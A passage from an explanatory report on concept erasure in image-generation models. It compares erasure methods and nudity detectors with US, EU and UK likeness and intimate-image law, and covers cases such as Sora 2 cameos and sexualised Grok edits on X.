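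### More than two thousand concepts

A company that receives requests from the public may need to erase more than a hundred names. *Erasing Thousands of Concepts* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) erased 2,072 concepts together from Stable Diffusion 1.4: 949 celebrities, 693 artistic styles and 430 characters. Its method, ETC, represents a name as a distribution of vectors, because the text encoder gives "Chris Evans" a slightly different vector in every sentence.

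To find this distribution, Seo and colleagues put each name into 2,582 sentences written by ChatGPT, such as one about someone lighting a small fire on a snowy path. They compressed the resulting vectors to 32 dimensions and fitted a mixture of four Student's t-distributions, bell-shaped curves that allow for more outliers than the normal distribution does:

$$P(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \pi_i \, t(z \mid \mu_i, \Sigma_i, \nu)$$

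Here $z$ is a compressed vector, $\pi_i$ is the weight of curve $i$, $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ set its centre and spread, and $\nu$ controls how many outliers to expect. The method erases vectors in the dense middle of the distribution and uses those in the thin outer region to represent everything nearby that the model should keep, so nobody has to list the neighbours.

Each target also needs a replacement, and ETC uses a blend of three others, which for Chris Evans were Tom Cruise, Leonardo DiCaprio and Chris Hemsworth. The method looks for a formula $Az + b$ that moves Evans's distribution as close as possible to the combined distribution of the three. One such formula can't match three separate clusters, so the result tends to land somewhere between them, and in Seo and colleagues' example the model drew an unfamiliar face. This suits likeness law better than swapping one celebrity for another,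 as the method SELECT did, because a face that nobody can identify shouldn't infringe anyone's rights.

A small network added to the model then learns to move the target vectors and leave the others unchanged. It has eight sub-networks and uses six of them for any given vector, so different sub-networks can specialise in different names.

For their largest test, Seo and colleagues used 203 people instead of a classifier. They showed them pairs of pictures, one from the original model and one from an edited model, and asked whether the edited model's picture still showed the named person, style or character. These are the results for celebrities.

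| Method | Erased people still visible | Retained people still visible |
|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 87.9% | 90.1% |
| MACE | 39.6% | 46.8% |
| UCE | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| CPE | 16.4% | 54.4% |
| ETC | 9.9% | 68.8% |

MACE did badly at a scale it was not designed for. People saw the erased celebrities in its pictures almost as often as the retained ones. ETC did clearly better, with erased celebrities seen less often and retained ones more often. The 8,120 answers cover six methods, three kinds of concept and both erased and retained names, so each figure rests on roughly 225 answers, enough to show a difference between ETC and MACE but too few to confirm small differences. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, where ETC erased 515 concepts, people still saw the erased celebrities in 23.1% of pictures and the retained ones in 72.9%.

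In a smaller experiment, which erased 50 celebrities and used the GIPHY program as the judge, ETC's rate for erased people was 0.24%. In the large test, human judges put it at 9.9%. The large test also erased far more concepts, so the difference doesn't prove that people recognise faces the program misses. But a developer who quoted only the 0.24% would give a very optimistic picture.

### Recognition by a program and by the public

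The human judges came closer to the legal test than the GIPHY program did, because California's statute and the NO FAKES bill both depend on whether the person is identifiable. But the judges had more help than an ordinary viewer, since they saw the original picture and the name next to the edited one. Someone scrolling through social media would see only the edited picture, though a caption, a familiar suit or a podium might suggest who it is meant to be.

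Vanna White's case shows that context can identify a person without her face or name. The GIPHY program would find no human face in Samsung's advertisement, and a model with her name erased could still draw a robot in a blonde wig turning letters on a game-show board. A prompt can also produce a real person's face without naming them, for instance by asking for the actor who plays Captain America. Lu and colleagues tested synonyms mainly on objects, because objects have more precise synonyms than people do, so their 4.3% figure applies to prompts that use the person's name.

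People can also share a name. MACE can separate Bill Clinton from Bill Murray, who share only a first name, but the American actor Chris Evans has the same full name as a well-known British broadcaster. If the broadcaster asked a developer to remove him, erasing "Chris Evans" would mostly remove the actor, who might have licensed his likeness to someone else. The developer could instead erase "Chris Evans, British radio presenter", if the model represents the two men separately.

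The choice of test subjects makes erasure look easier than it would be for most people with a likeness right. Seo and colleagues chose their celebrities from 2,306 whom the GIPHY program can identify. This was necessary for automatic measurement, but it leaves out anyone moderately famous, such as a local politician or an actor in one television series, whom a hundred thousand people might recognise but the program might not.

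### People whom the model never learned

An image model often has no concept of a private person to erase. Verma and colleagues estimate that a model needs at least a few hundred pictures of someone before it can imitate their face from a name, and most people have far fewer in any training set. A user can supply the missing information by uploading a photograph. An image-editing model turns the photograph into vectors that steer the new picture along with the prompt, so "show this man being arrested" works without his name, and erasing the name from the model would not prevent it.

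Users of an open model can also teach it a new face. DreamBooth, a method that Google researchers published in 2022, does this with three to five photographs. People often store the result as a LoRA adapter, the same kind of small file that MACE uses to erase someone from a model. If someone shares an adapter made to draw a named woman without her permission, it could count as a tool for making unauthorised replicas under the NO FAKES bill. The original model's developer couldn't have erased her before release, because the model hadn't yet learned her face.

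A developer could make an image editor unable to preserve any face from an uploaded photograph, but then nobody could use it to retouch their own wedding pictures. People can protect themselves a little by cloaking their photographs, or adding faint distortions that disrupt a model's training. Lu and colleagues point out that this works only for pictures not yet online.

Testing also has to change for private people. Celebrity classifiers and panels of strangers wouldn't recognise them, although their friends and employers would. A developer could use face-matching software to compare the new picture with the uploaded one, but would still need to know whether the person in the photograph had agreed.

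### Registering consent in Sora 2

OpenAI tried to record people's consent directly when it released Sora 2, its video generator, with a social app on 30 September 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves speaking and turning their heads, which created a "cameo" of their face and voice. They could keep the cameo to themselves, share it with chosen people or let everyone use it, and they could withdraw permission later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, opened his to everyone, and users promptly made videos of him stealing graphics cards from a Target store. Because he had consented to such use, erasing "Sam Altman" from the model would have blocked videos that he allowed.

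Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, said it got past the registration check within a day by imitating public figures with footage from interviews and company presentations. The system also had to recognise people who had not registered. The face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, appeared in Sora videos without his permission. On 20 October, OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston, talent agencies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. It said it had strengthened its safeguards and repeated its support for the NO FAKES Act.

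At launch, OpenAI used a blunter rule for private people, restricting uploads of photographs that showed realistic people. This kept out pictures of unsuspecting colleagues, but also family photographs whose subjects would have agreed.

Living people had to opt in to the use of their likeness, but OpenAI initially allowed videos of dead historical figures, who couldn't register. Users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her generated videos of her father, the comedian Robin Williams. On 16 October OpenAI paused videos of King at his estate's request. It said there were strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that representatives of someone recently deceased could ask it to stop using that person's likeness.

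The NO FAKES bill would set up a different register for the dead. Heirs would control a person's likeness for ten years after death. They could then renew the right in five-year periods, for up to 70 years in total, if they showed recent authorised public use. King died in 1968, so his estate would have 90 days from the law's effective date to register, and its right would end in 2038 at the latest. Selling recordings of his speeches would probably be enough to show public use. The family of a private person who died that year would usually have no such use to show, so the bill would give them no way to stop a stranger from publishing a realistic video of their relative.

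## Nudity, explicitness and obscenity

In a likeness case, the first question is whom a picture shows. In the law on sexual images, it also matters which parts of the body are bare and what the person is doing. Laws in the United States, the European Union and Britain list different body parts. NudeNet, the detector that most researchers use to test nudity erasure, has a longer list than any of them. A model can therefore score better when tested with NudeNet while showing more of the parts that a law names.

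### The Miller test

American courts still use the three-part test for obscenity that the US Supreme Court set in the appeal of Marvin Miller, who had mailed unsolicited brochures for sex books and a film. To be obscene, material must appeal to prurient interest, present sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious value. At most the second condition concerns something visible in a picture.

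A prurient interest is roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex. The law must specifically define the kind of sexual conduct covered, and the Court's examples included real or simulated sexual acts and lewd exhibition of the genitals. In Pope v. Illinois (1987), the Court added that jurors should judge value as a reasonable person would, regardless of the local view.

The other two conditions vary from place to place. The Court wrote in Miller that people in Maine or Mississippi need not accept what people in Las Vegas or New York tolerate. The same file could therefore be obscene in one town and lawful in another.

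Nudity alone does not make a work legally obscene in the United States. In 1974 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Georgia cinema manager who had shown *Carnal Knowledge*, a film with some nudity but no explicit sex. A year later, in *Erznoznik v. Jacksonville*, it struck down a Florida city's ban on drive-in films that showed bare buttocks, female breasts or pubic areas on a screen visible from the street. The ban applied much the same rule as a body-part detector does, and the Court objected that the ban would cover a baby's buttocks, the body of a war victim and perhaps news footage of an art exhibition.

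### Three legal lists

Intimate-image laws use lists of body parts. The US Take It Down Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 federal statute. That definition lists the uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, and the nipple of a female past puberty, but not bare buttocks. It also covers sexually explicit conduct and certain pictures of sexual fluids.

Recital 12 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, explains a new ban on AI systems for making intimate images without consent. It lists intimate content as "the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae", and sexually explicit activity. The word "notably" comes before the list, so it may not be complete. The depiction must also be realistic, meaning that the face, voice or body seems credible even if the scene around it does not. The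 ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

For edited pictures, the European definition also depends on the original. The ban covers edits that uncover more of the body, but not changes to the background or contrast of an existing nude. A detector that receives only the finished picture can't distinguish the two cases.

The UK's definition for England and Wales is the broadest. The Sexual Offences Act 2003, amended in 2023, covers a person in an "intimate state", which includes sexual acts, using the toilet, and exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. "Exposed" includes parts visible through wet or transparent clothing and parts covered only by underwear, so a picture of someone in a bra and pants can qualify. It also includes parts hidden by an object or by digital alteration, if the hidden area is no larger than underwear would typically cover. The definition excludes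 anything of a kind ordinarily seen in public, except breastfeeding.

The table applies the three lists to some ordinary pictures, assuming that each law's other requirements, such as an identifiable person and a lack of consent, are met. None of the pictures would be obscene under Miller merely because of which body parts are bare.

| Picture | US list | EU list | UK definition | NudeNet's labels |
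|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in a bikini on a beach | Outside | Outside | Probably outside | Belly, armpits, feet |
| Woman in opaque underwear in a bedroom | Outside | Outside | Inside | Belly, perhaps armpits and feet |
| Naked woman from behind | Outside, unless the anus or pubic area shows | Inside | Inside | Buttocks, perhaps feet |
| Topless woman in a bedroom | Inside | Inside | Inside | Female breasts, belly |
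| Man in swimming trunks | Outside | Probably outside | Probably outside | Male breasts, belly, armpits, feet |

The bikini is only "probably" outside the UK definition because the setting matters. A bikini is an ordinary sight on a beach, but if a generator puts one on a woman in her office, a court would have to decide whether that is also ordinarily seen in public, and whether a bikini counts as underwear. The man is a little uncertain too, because the European text could cover all nipples or only women's, depending on which words "female" modifies. In Britain, the Court of Appeal held in a 2008 voyeurism case that "breasts" meant women's breasts, which suggests the same reading here.

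### NudeNet's nine labels

NudeNet, an open-source program from 2019, draws a box around each body part it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. Nine of its labels are for exposed parts: armpits, belly, buttocks, feet, anus, female breasts, male breasts, female genitalia and male genitalia. This long list suits selective censoring, one of the program's original uses, in which the operator chooses which parts to cover. It is less suitable when researchers use the total across all nine labels to measure the amount of nudity.

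The set of nine labels also has no separate label for a nipple or the pubic area, and none for a sexual act. A picture of two people having sex mostly under a sheet could therefore get a lower count than a picture of a swimmer.

Researchers also have to choose the minimum confidence score at which a NudeNet detection counts. Three papers from 2026 used cut-offs of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.8, so their counts would be hard to compare even if they included the same labels.

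### A falling total and a rising count

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleErasure*, publish their NudeNet counts label by label, so readers can sort them by a legal list. They tested erasure on Infinity-2B, which builds a picture from coarse to fine, using 931 prompts from the sexual category of I2P, a collection of real-world prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. One picture can contain several detections.

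The unedited model gave 1,042 detections, but only 303 were of body parts on the EU list: 283 female breasts, 17 buttocks, 3 genitalia and no anuses. Another 485 were of armpits. The table regroups Wang and colleagues' figures, using female breasts as the nearest label to the EU's breasts, nipples and areolae.

| Method | All nine labels | Parts on the EU list | Armpits, belly, feet and male breasts |
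|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 1,042 | 303 | 739 |
| SLD, medium | 744 | 201 | 543 |
| UCE | 646 | 345 | 301 |
| RECE | 549 | 278 | 271 |
| SLD, strong | 474 | 153 | 321 |
| ESD-x | 466 | 146 | 320 |
| ESD-u | 296 | 82 | 214 |
| ScaleErasure | 182 | 46 | 136 |

After Unified Concept Editing (UCE), total detections fell by 38%, but detections of parts on the EU list rose by 14%. Nearly all of the fall came from armpit detections, which dropped from 485 to 104. Detections of female breasts rose from 283 to 303, and those of genitalia from 3 to 22. If the EU list also covers male nipples, detections of listed parts rose from 331 to 358.

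The regrouping also changes the ranking. The medium setting of SLD, which steers the model away from unsafe content during generation, is the worst of the seven methods by the total but better than both UCE and RECE by the EU list. The two measures give similar results for most of the other methods. ScaleErasure, for instance, reduced the total by 83% and the parts on the EU list by 85%.

These are counts of detections, not of unlawful pictures. Many of the people in the pictures may not exist, and some detections are surely wrong. The result is also weak evidence against UCE, since Wang and colleagues had to adapt it from Stable Diffusion to a quite different kind of model. But it shows that the total number of NudeNet detections can fall while the detections that matter most legally increase.

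ScaleErasure, their own method, works on the model's raw predictions. At each of the middle scales, it runs the model on the user's prompt, on a list of unsafe words and on a safe phrase. It finds the parts of the picture most closely associated with the unsafe words and replaces the usual guidance there with

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{none}} + \beta\,(\ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell_{\text{unsafe}})$$

where each $\ell$ is a set of predictions, for no prompt, the safe phrase and the unsafe words, and $\beta$ is the guidance strength. The safe phrase was "a person wearing clothes". When Wang and colleagues tried "a fully clothed person", NudeNet counted 215 detections, and with "a modestly dressed person" it counted 168. Some of that difference could come from longer sleeves.

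### Two checks on the same pictures

NudeNet can also disagree with other programs about whether a picture contains nudity at all. *VisualErase*, which trains a model on pairs of naked and clothed pictures, scored the same outputs with NudeNet, using a cut-off of 0.45, and with a stricter check built on LlavaGuard, a vision-language model for finding unsafe images. The stricter check counted a picture as nude only if female breasts or nipples, genitalia, an anus or bare buttocks were recognisable. Male chests, underwear and swimwear didn't count. The check's list is close to the EU's but leaves out the pubic area.

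| Model, given ordinary prompts for nudity | NudeNet | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 94.1% | 35.6% |
| ESD | 21.2% | 2.5% |
| UCE | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| MACE | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| VisualErase | 1.7% | 0.0% |

NudeNet flagged nudity in about a quarter of the UCE model's cases, but the stricter check found none. Prompts written to get around an erasure usually bring back more nudity, though the measured increase depends heavily on the detector. In one such test of the VisualErase model, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases and the stricter check flagged none. NudeNet's false positives included men's torsos, clothed people, suits of armour, puppets and blurred patches that the model had drawn in place of a body.

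The stricter check makes errors too. It combines LlavaGuard's answers to two questions with NudeNet's confidence score, and the researchers set its cut-offs using 83 pictures with known labels. On those pictures it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 that showed nudity. A result of zero therefore suggests that nudity was rare, not necessarily absent. The check also counts blurring as successful suppression, but the UK definition can still cover a blurred picture if the blur hides no more than underwear would.

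Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found disagreement in both directions. They scored pictures with NudeNet, using a high cut-off of 0.8 because of its false positives, and with Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model. Qwen3-VL classified each picture as showing no person, a covered person, partial nudity or full nudity. The results below are for 151 prompts intended to produce nudity, and EBSG is their own method.

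| Method | NudeNet flags | Qwen3-VL: full nudity | Qwen3-VL: no person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 88.7% | 74.2% | 0.7% |
| UCE | 79.5% | 65.6% | 0.7% |
| ESD | 69.5% | 31.1% | 4.0% |
| RECE | 13.9% | 1.3% | 28.5% |
| EBSG | 9.3% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| SAFREE with SGF | 6.0% | 25.8% | 4.0% |

The last method, which combines two techniques that steer generation, did best when measured with NudeNet. But Qwen3-VL found full nudity in about 39 of its pictures, and NudeNet could have flagged at most 9 of those. So NudeNet can miss a good deal of nudity at a high cut-off, as well as being oversensitive. RECE's scores were low for a different reason. More than a quarter of its pictures had no person in them, so they contained no nudity to detect.

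Kil and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL's labels with those of 20 human volunteers. On 43 sexual pictures, the model's labels matched the majority's 93% of the time, counting covered and partly nude people as one group. But across all eight kinds of harmful content in the study, the model labeled too many pictures as full violations. It gave 85 pictures that label, and the volunteers agreed on only 32. The 25.8% in the table may therefore be somewhat too high.

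The instructions to the model don't match the legal lists either. They count swimsuits, lingerie and "topless but wearing bottoms" as partial nudity, which counts towards the success rate. A realistic picture of a topless woman would fall within the US, EU and UK definitions, so a method could get a perfect success rate even if every picture showed a topless woman in jeans. The instructions also list "fully exposed breasts" under full nudity, so the same picture fits both categories.

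### How the definition enters the training

The choice of definition affects erasure methods as well as their test results. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrains only the text encoder, not the image generator. It starts from pairs of unsafe and safe prompts, such as "a topless woman in garden" and "a woman in summer dress in garden". A small network is trained to tell the two kinds of prompt apart by their vectors, while the text encoder is trained to make this impossible. The objective also keeps the vectors for the safe prompts near their original values.

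They also prove a limit on how often the edited model can still produce nudity. Let $R_c$ be the probability of a nude picture when the prompt asks for one, and $R_a$ the probability when the prompt is one of the safe alternatives. Then

$$R_c \le R_a + \tfrac{1}{2}d$$

Here $d$ is twice the largest gap that any classifier in a suitably broad set can find between the two groups of vectors. Suppose $R_a$ is 1%, and the best classifier labels 60% of the nude prompts as nude but also 50% of the safe ones. The gap is 0.1, so $d$ is 0.2 and $R_c$ can be at most 11%. The proof works because the image generator receives only the vectors. If no classifier can distinguish the two groups, the generator must respond to them alike on average.

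The proof holds for any function that returns 1 if a picture shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. A developer could use the EU's list of body parts, if a program could recognise them reliably. But the guarantee is useful only if the safe prompts rarely produce the concept. $R_a$ should be close to 0 with the EU list, but it could be close to 1 with all nine NudeNet labels, which would make the limit worthless. A woman in a summer dress, for example, may well have bare armpits and feet. The Miller test doesn't fit the proof, because whether a work is obscene depends on more than the picture.

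VisualErase used NudeNet's detections to mark where clothing should go in its training images, and an image editor then painted the clothes on. The researchers made 109 pairs of pictures this way and trained the model to turn the original in each pair into the clothed version.

### Nudity without sex

Jenkins v. Georgia, the case about the film *Carnal Knowledge*, distinguished nudity from sexual conduct, but most erasure methods treat them as one category. The ScaleErasure experiment used "nudity, sexual, explicit, porn, erotic, fetish" as its unsafe words, which treats a life model in a drawing class the same way as pornography.

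EBSG, the method by Kil and colleagues, makes a finer division possible. It splits sexual content into families such as naked bodies, sexual acts and suggestive poses, each with example phrases, example pictures and safe replacements. While the model generates a picture, the program measures how closely the prompt's effect matches sexual content in general. Once the match passes a threshold, it uses attention maps to assign each place in the picture to the best-fitting family, and adds this correction to the noise estimate:

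$$s \sum_f M_f \odot (d_f^{\text{safe}} - d_f^{\text{harm}})$$

$M_f$ marks the places assigned to family $f$, the two $d$ terms are the directions in which the safe and harmful phrases steer the picture, and $s$ sets the strength.

A developer could in principle delete the family for naked bodies and keep the one for sexual acts. That would be closer to obscenity law, though further from intimate-image law, which covers both. Kil and colleagues did not test this. Their method had the same 98.3% success rate on 60 sexual prompts whether it used separate families or averaged them into one, so there is no evidence yet that the model can lose one family and keep the other.

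### Mostly women

In the ScaleErasure experiment, NudeNet detected female breasts or genitalia 285 times in the unedited model's images, and male ones 29 times. For a larger version of the same generator, the counts were 317 and 23. Two harder sets of prompts produced 100 female detections and 1 male, and 70 female and 14 male. Some of this imbalance comes from the content of the prompts, and some from NudeNet, which has to infer a person's sex from the picture. But a model trained on captioned pictures from the web has probably also learned that "nude" usually means a naked woman.

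This matters when a developer erases the word. ESD, for example, removes whatever the word adds to a picture, so if the word adds a woman's body, the edit will mainly target women's bodies. Several methods fit this pattern, though the counts for male nudity are too small to prove much.

| Method | Change in female detections | Change in male detections |
|---|---|---|
| SLD, medium | −36% | −7% |
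| ESD-x | −55% | −31% |
| ESD-u | −73% | −62% |
| ScaleErasure | −88% | −90% |
| UCE | +11% | −24% |

A developer who wants safeguards to cover male nudity should therefore name it as a target and test for it separately. The opposite risk is that the model gets worse at drawing fully dressed women. OpenAI found a similar problem in 2022, when its first filter for sexual content in DALL-E 2's training data reduced the number of women in the model's pictures generally. It then adjusted the filter.

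### Art and medicine

Most of the replacements in these methods are clothed people. They suit requests for pornography, but are poor answers to requests for a marble Venus, an anatomy plate or a leaflet on checking for breast cancer. The law makes exceptions for such pictures. Miller exempts works of serious artistic or scientific value. The European Union says its ban does not affect nudes that show no identifiable person, or non-realistic artistic nudes that do not realistically show a real person's intimate parts. The ban also does not cover medical simulations and mammograms when the patient consents, and it allows doctors exceptional use in an emergency when the patient cannot consent.

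A model could lose this material, including the whole tradition of the nude in painting, and still score nearly the same on the standard tests of image quality. ScaleErasure, VisualErase and EBSG all use captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and few of those captions call for a nude. A better test would include prompts for sculpture, life drawing, childbirth and surgery, with people judging whether the results are still usable.

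Social media provides more evidence. Platforms have used nudity detectors for years, and in two cases they blocked images that their own rules sensibly allowed. In 2020 Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, although the company's rules allowed nudity for that purpose. Facebook restored the post, and its Oversight Board later criticised the lack of human review. Facebook also blocked a picture of the Venus of Willendorf, a limestone figure roughly 30,000 years old, and apologised in 2018, saying that it had an exception for statues.

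Filtering adult content out of training data can also remove acceptable images. Stability AI filtered the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 this way in 2022, then found that it had discarded many ordinary pictures of people. Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people from the model. The company loosened the filter for version 2.1, released about two weeks later.

### The case for a wide margin

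A developer might reply that a broad detector is deliberate. If letting through one intimate image does far more harm than blocking a holiday photograph, then it makes sense to block doubtful cases. Let $F$ be the cost of blocking a lawful picture and $M$ the cost of missing an unlawful one. A filter with a reliable estimate $p$ that a picture is unlawful should block it when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

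If letting unlawful content through is 19 times as bad as blocking lawful content, the filter should block anything with more than a 5% chance of being unlawful. Most of what it blocks could then be lawful. A company can also set a stricter rule than the law, for instance because schools use its product.

This is a good argument for a broad filter. By the same reasoning, the stricter check in VisualErase would make a poor filter, because it missed about one in five nude pictures in its calibration set. It works better for counting recognisable nudity, where false alarms matter as much as misses.

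The argument is much weaker as a defence of measuring erasure by adding up nine labels. A margin helps only if pictures with bare armpits are more likely to be unlawful, and if reducing their number also reduces the number of unlawful pictures. With UCE, armpit detections fell by 79% while detections of breasts and genitalia increased. The margin also burdens women more, because their ordinary clothes, sports and medical care involve more of what the detectors flag.

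A company can keep a wide margin in its filter and still publish counts for each body part. Li and colleagues' *Beyond Text Prompts* gives such counts for pictures from 4,703 prompts. ESD, UCE and SPM, another erasure method, still left exposed buttocks and female breasts in the pictures, both on the EU list.

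## Sexual images of real people made without consent

On 2 December 2026, the European Union began to apply a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies when an image looks realistic, shows an identifiable person, shows intimate parts or sexual activity, and was made without that person's consent. Most concept erasure removes single concepts rather than combinations like this one, and an image model can't learn from pictures and captions whether someone consented.

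### Four conditions at once

The ban is in Article 5(1)(ba) of the AI Act, which the European Union amended in July 2026. It covers video and audio as well as still pictures. Under recital 12, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles, a fake need not match the person's real appearance to be covered. This matters because a program that "undresses" a photograph has to invent the body under the clothes.

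Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must be for the particular picture or edit. Suppose a performer signs an agreement that lets a studio generate one nude portrait of her from a publicity photograph. Her former partner then uploads the same photograph to the same program, types the same prompt and gets an identical picture. The ban covers what he did but not what the studio did, and nobody could tell from the pictures alone which one she had consented to. Even if she had posted nude photographs of herself, that wouldn't count as consent to his picture.

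The table shows where a program could find evidence of each condition, and what else a model would lose if a developer erased it.

| Condition | Evidence in the picture | Evidence in the prompt or upload | Lawful pictures lost by erasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Usually clear | Sometimes, as in "photo of" or "cartoon of" | Everything that looks like a photograph |
| Identifiable person | A face, but not whose it is | A name, or a photograph of someone | News, satire and ordinary portraits |
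| Intimate parts or sexual activity | Usually clear | Often clear, though users can find euphemisms | Art, medicine and nudes of invented adults |
| No consent | None | None, though a user can claim to have consent | None, because there is nothing to erase |

For an edited picture, a program also needs the original, because of the exemption in Article 5(1b) described in the previous section. The ban covers users only if they use a system in order to make such material, so it doesn't apply to someone who makes it by accident. The prompt will often be the best evidence of the user's purpose.

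Article 5(1)(bb) separately bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, explains that this ban takes its definitions from a 2011 EU directive. Those definitions include realistic images of children who do not exist, so the ban applies even without an identifiable victim, and consent is irrelevant. There is an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, and Recital 13 gives police investigations and tests of a system's compliance as examples. A company therefore has to check that national law provides such a defence before testing its own safeguards.

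### Why erasing one condition removes too much

Erasing nudity, the obvious target because it has a visual form, would also stop a model from making the studio's portrait, a nude of an invented adult or an anatomical drawing, all of which the ban allows. EU law doesn't require this erasure either. Recital 12 states that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

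Erasing people from a model is even less promising, because most victims are private individuals whose faces the model never learned. The user supplies the face by uploading a photograph. A developer also can't erase real people as a group and keep invented ones, because a real face differs from a realistic invented one only in that someone has it, not in any feature of the face itself.

Even two conditions together are hard to target with the formula-based edits described earlier. Let $a$ be the text vector for a person and $n$ the vector for nudity, and suppose the text encoder represents the combination as $a + n$. The developer wants a new matrix $W$ that treats the combination differently from the old one but still treats each part as before. Preserving the parts means that $Wa = W^{\text{old}}a$ and $Wn = W^{\text{old}}n$. It follows that

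$$W(a+n) = Wa + Wn = W^{\text{old}}(a+n)$$

so the edit leaves the combination exactly as it was. Real text encoders don't simply add vectors, which leaves some room, and retraining can change parts of the model that are not linear. But image models are useful largely because they can combine things that never appeared together in the training data. A model that can draw a particular woman and can draw naked bodies will usually be able to draw her naked.

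### Erasing a combination

Erasing a combination of concepts is different from erasing a long list of them. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) removed ten objects from Z-Image in one edit, turning cats into dogs, bananas into apples and umbrellas into swords, with little loss elsewhere. The edited model should avoid every object on the list, but a model that follows the EU's conditions should avoid only pictures that meet all of them and should still draw each element separately.

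*Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic attempt to remove a combination of concepts from an image model. Its standard example is a child drinking wine. Children, drinking and wine are each harmless, but together they make a picture of underage drinking. The aim was a model that no longer produces the combination but can still draw a child or a glass of wine.

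In the first of COGFD's two stages, GPT-4 draws up a graph of related phrases. For example, it splits "kids drink wine" into its parts and lists phrases with the same theme, such as "minor imbibes wine". A second GPT-4 agent checks the result. In one case it corrected "youth drinks beverage", which would have included lemonade, to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages".

The second stage retrains the model's cross-attention layers. For any phrase $p$, let $D(p)$ be the distance between the noise estimates of the edited model and the original model, added up over the early steps of generation. If $m$ is the combination and $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are its parts, training minimises

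$$L = \alpha\, e^{-D(m)} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{\sum_i D(c_i)}$$

The first term shrinks as the edited model's response to the combination moves away from the original model's, and the second grows if the edited model's response to the separate parts moves away too. Nie and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, which gives most of the weight to protecting the parts.

The early steps matter because they determine which things appear together, while later steps fill in detail. Nie and colleagues retrained different ranges of steps, which count down from 1,000 to 0, and measured how well the pictures matched their prompts.

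| Steps retrained | Match for the combination | Match for its parts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| 1,000 to 750 | 22.4 | 29.8 |
| 750 to 500 | 29.6 | 29.9 |
| 250 to 0 | 31.0 | 30.2 |

Only the earliest range strongly suppressed the combination, and it lowered the score for the parts only slightly more than the other ranges did. Removing the graph's breakdown into parts reduced the score for the parts to 25.0, while removing its list of equivalent phrases left the score for the combination high, at 27.7.

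In another test, Nie and colleagues used COGFD and five existing methods to erase 100 pairs of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in sketch style. They kept training each model until it no longer produced the pair. Then they asked for pictures with only the object or only the style, such as a cat in another style or a sketch of something else, and used a classifier to check whether that object or style still appeared.

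| Method | Object still correct | Style still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| COGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| FMN | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| SALUN | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

SALUN preserved the model's ability to draw cats but not its ability to make sketches, and FMN did roughly the opposite. Each of these older methods seems to have prevented the combination by damaging one of its two concepts. COGFD came much closer to removing only the combination.

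Nie and colleagues also tested ten themes they considered harmful, training on one phrase from each theme and testing on 99 others. Human judges found far fewer harmful pictures from COGFD than from competing methods. The themes include drunk driving and smoking in pregnancy, which a health campaign might well want to illustrate, and "Muslim & Drinking", a lawful subject that some people would find offensive. Choosing a combination therefore takes as much judgement as choosing a single concept.

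None of these tests involved nudity, an identifiable person or consent, and the method seems likely to transfer badly to cases that do. It relies on phrases, and a victim's name may mean nothing to the model. Even if she is famous enough for the model to know her, COGFD works on the early steps, when a face is still vague enough to become someone else's. The celebrity eraser MACE trains mainly on later steps for this reason. An early edit against nude pictures of one woman might therefore affect other people with similar names. Reference pictures could add information that words leave out, but Li and colleagues warn in *Beyond Text Prompts* that erasing from pictures can also suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose, so this approach might also suppress yoga photographs.

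And even a perfect version would remove every nude picture of the performer in the earlier example, including the one she agreed to.

### Grok on X

The best-known case began in late December 2025, when Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, gained a picture-editing function. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, which users made and shared on X. Typically, a user replied to a woman's photograph and asked Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok posted the result publicly under her post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok had produced about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days.

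That estimate included images of people in swimwear and underwear. The EU's list of intimate content generally does not include such images, so the ban would not cover many of the images that caused the outrage. The broader British definition would probably cover more of them. A developer who wanted to prevent another such episode would need a stricter rule than the EU's.

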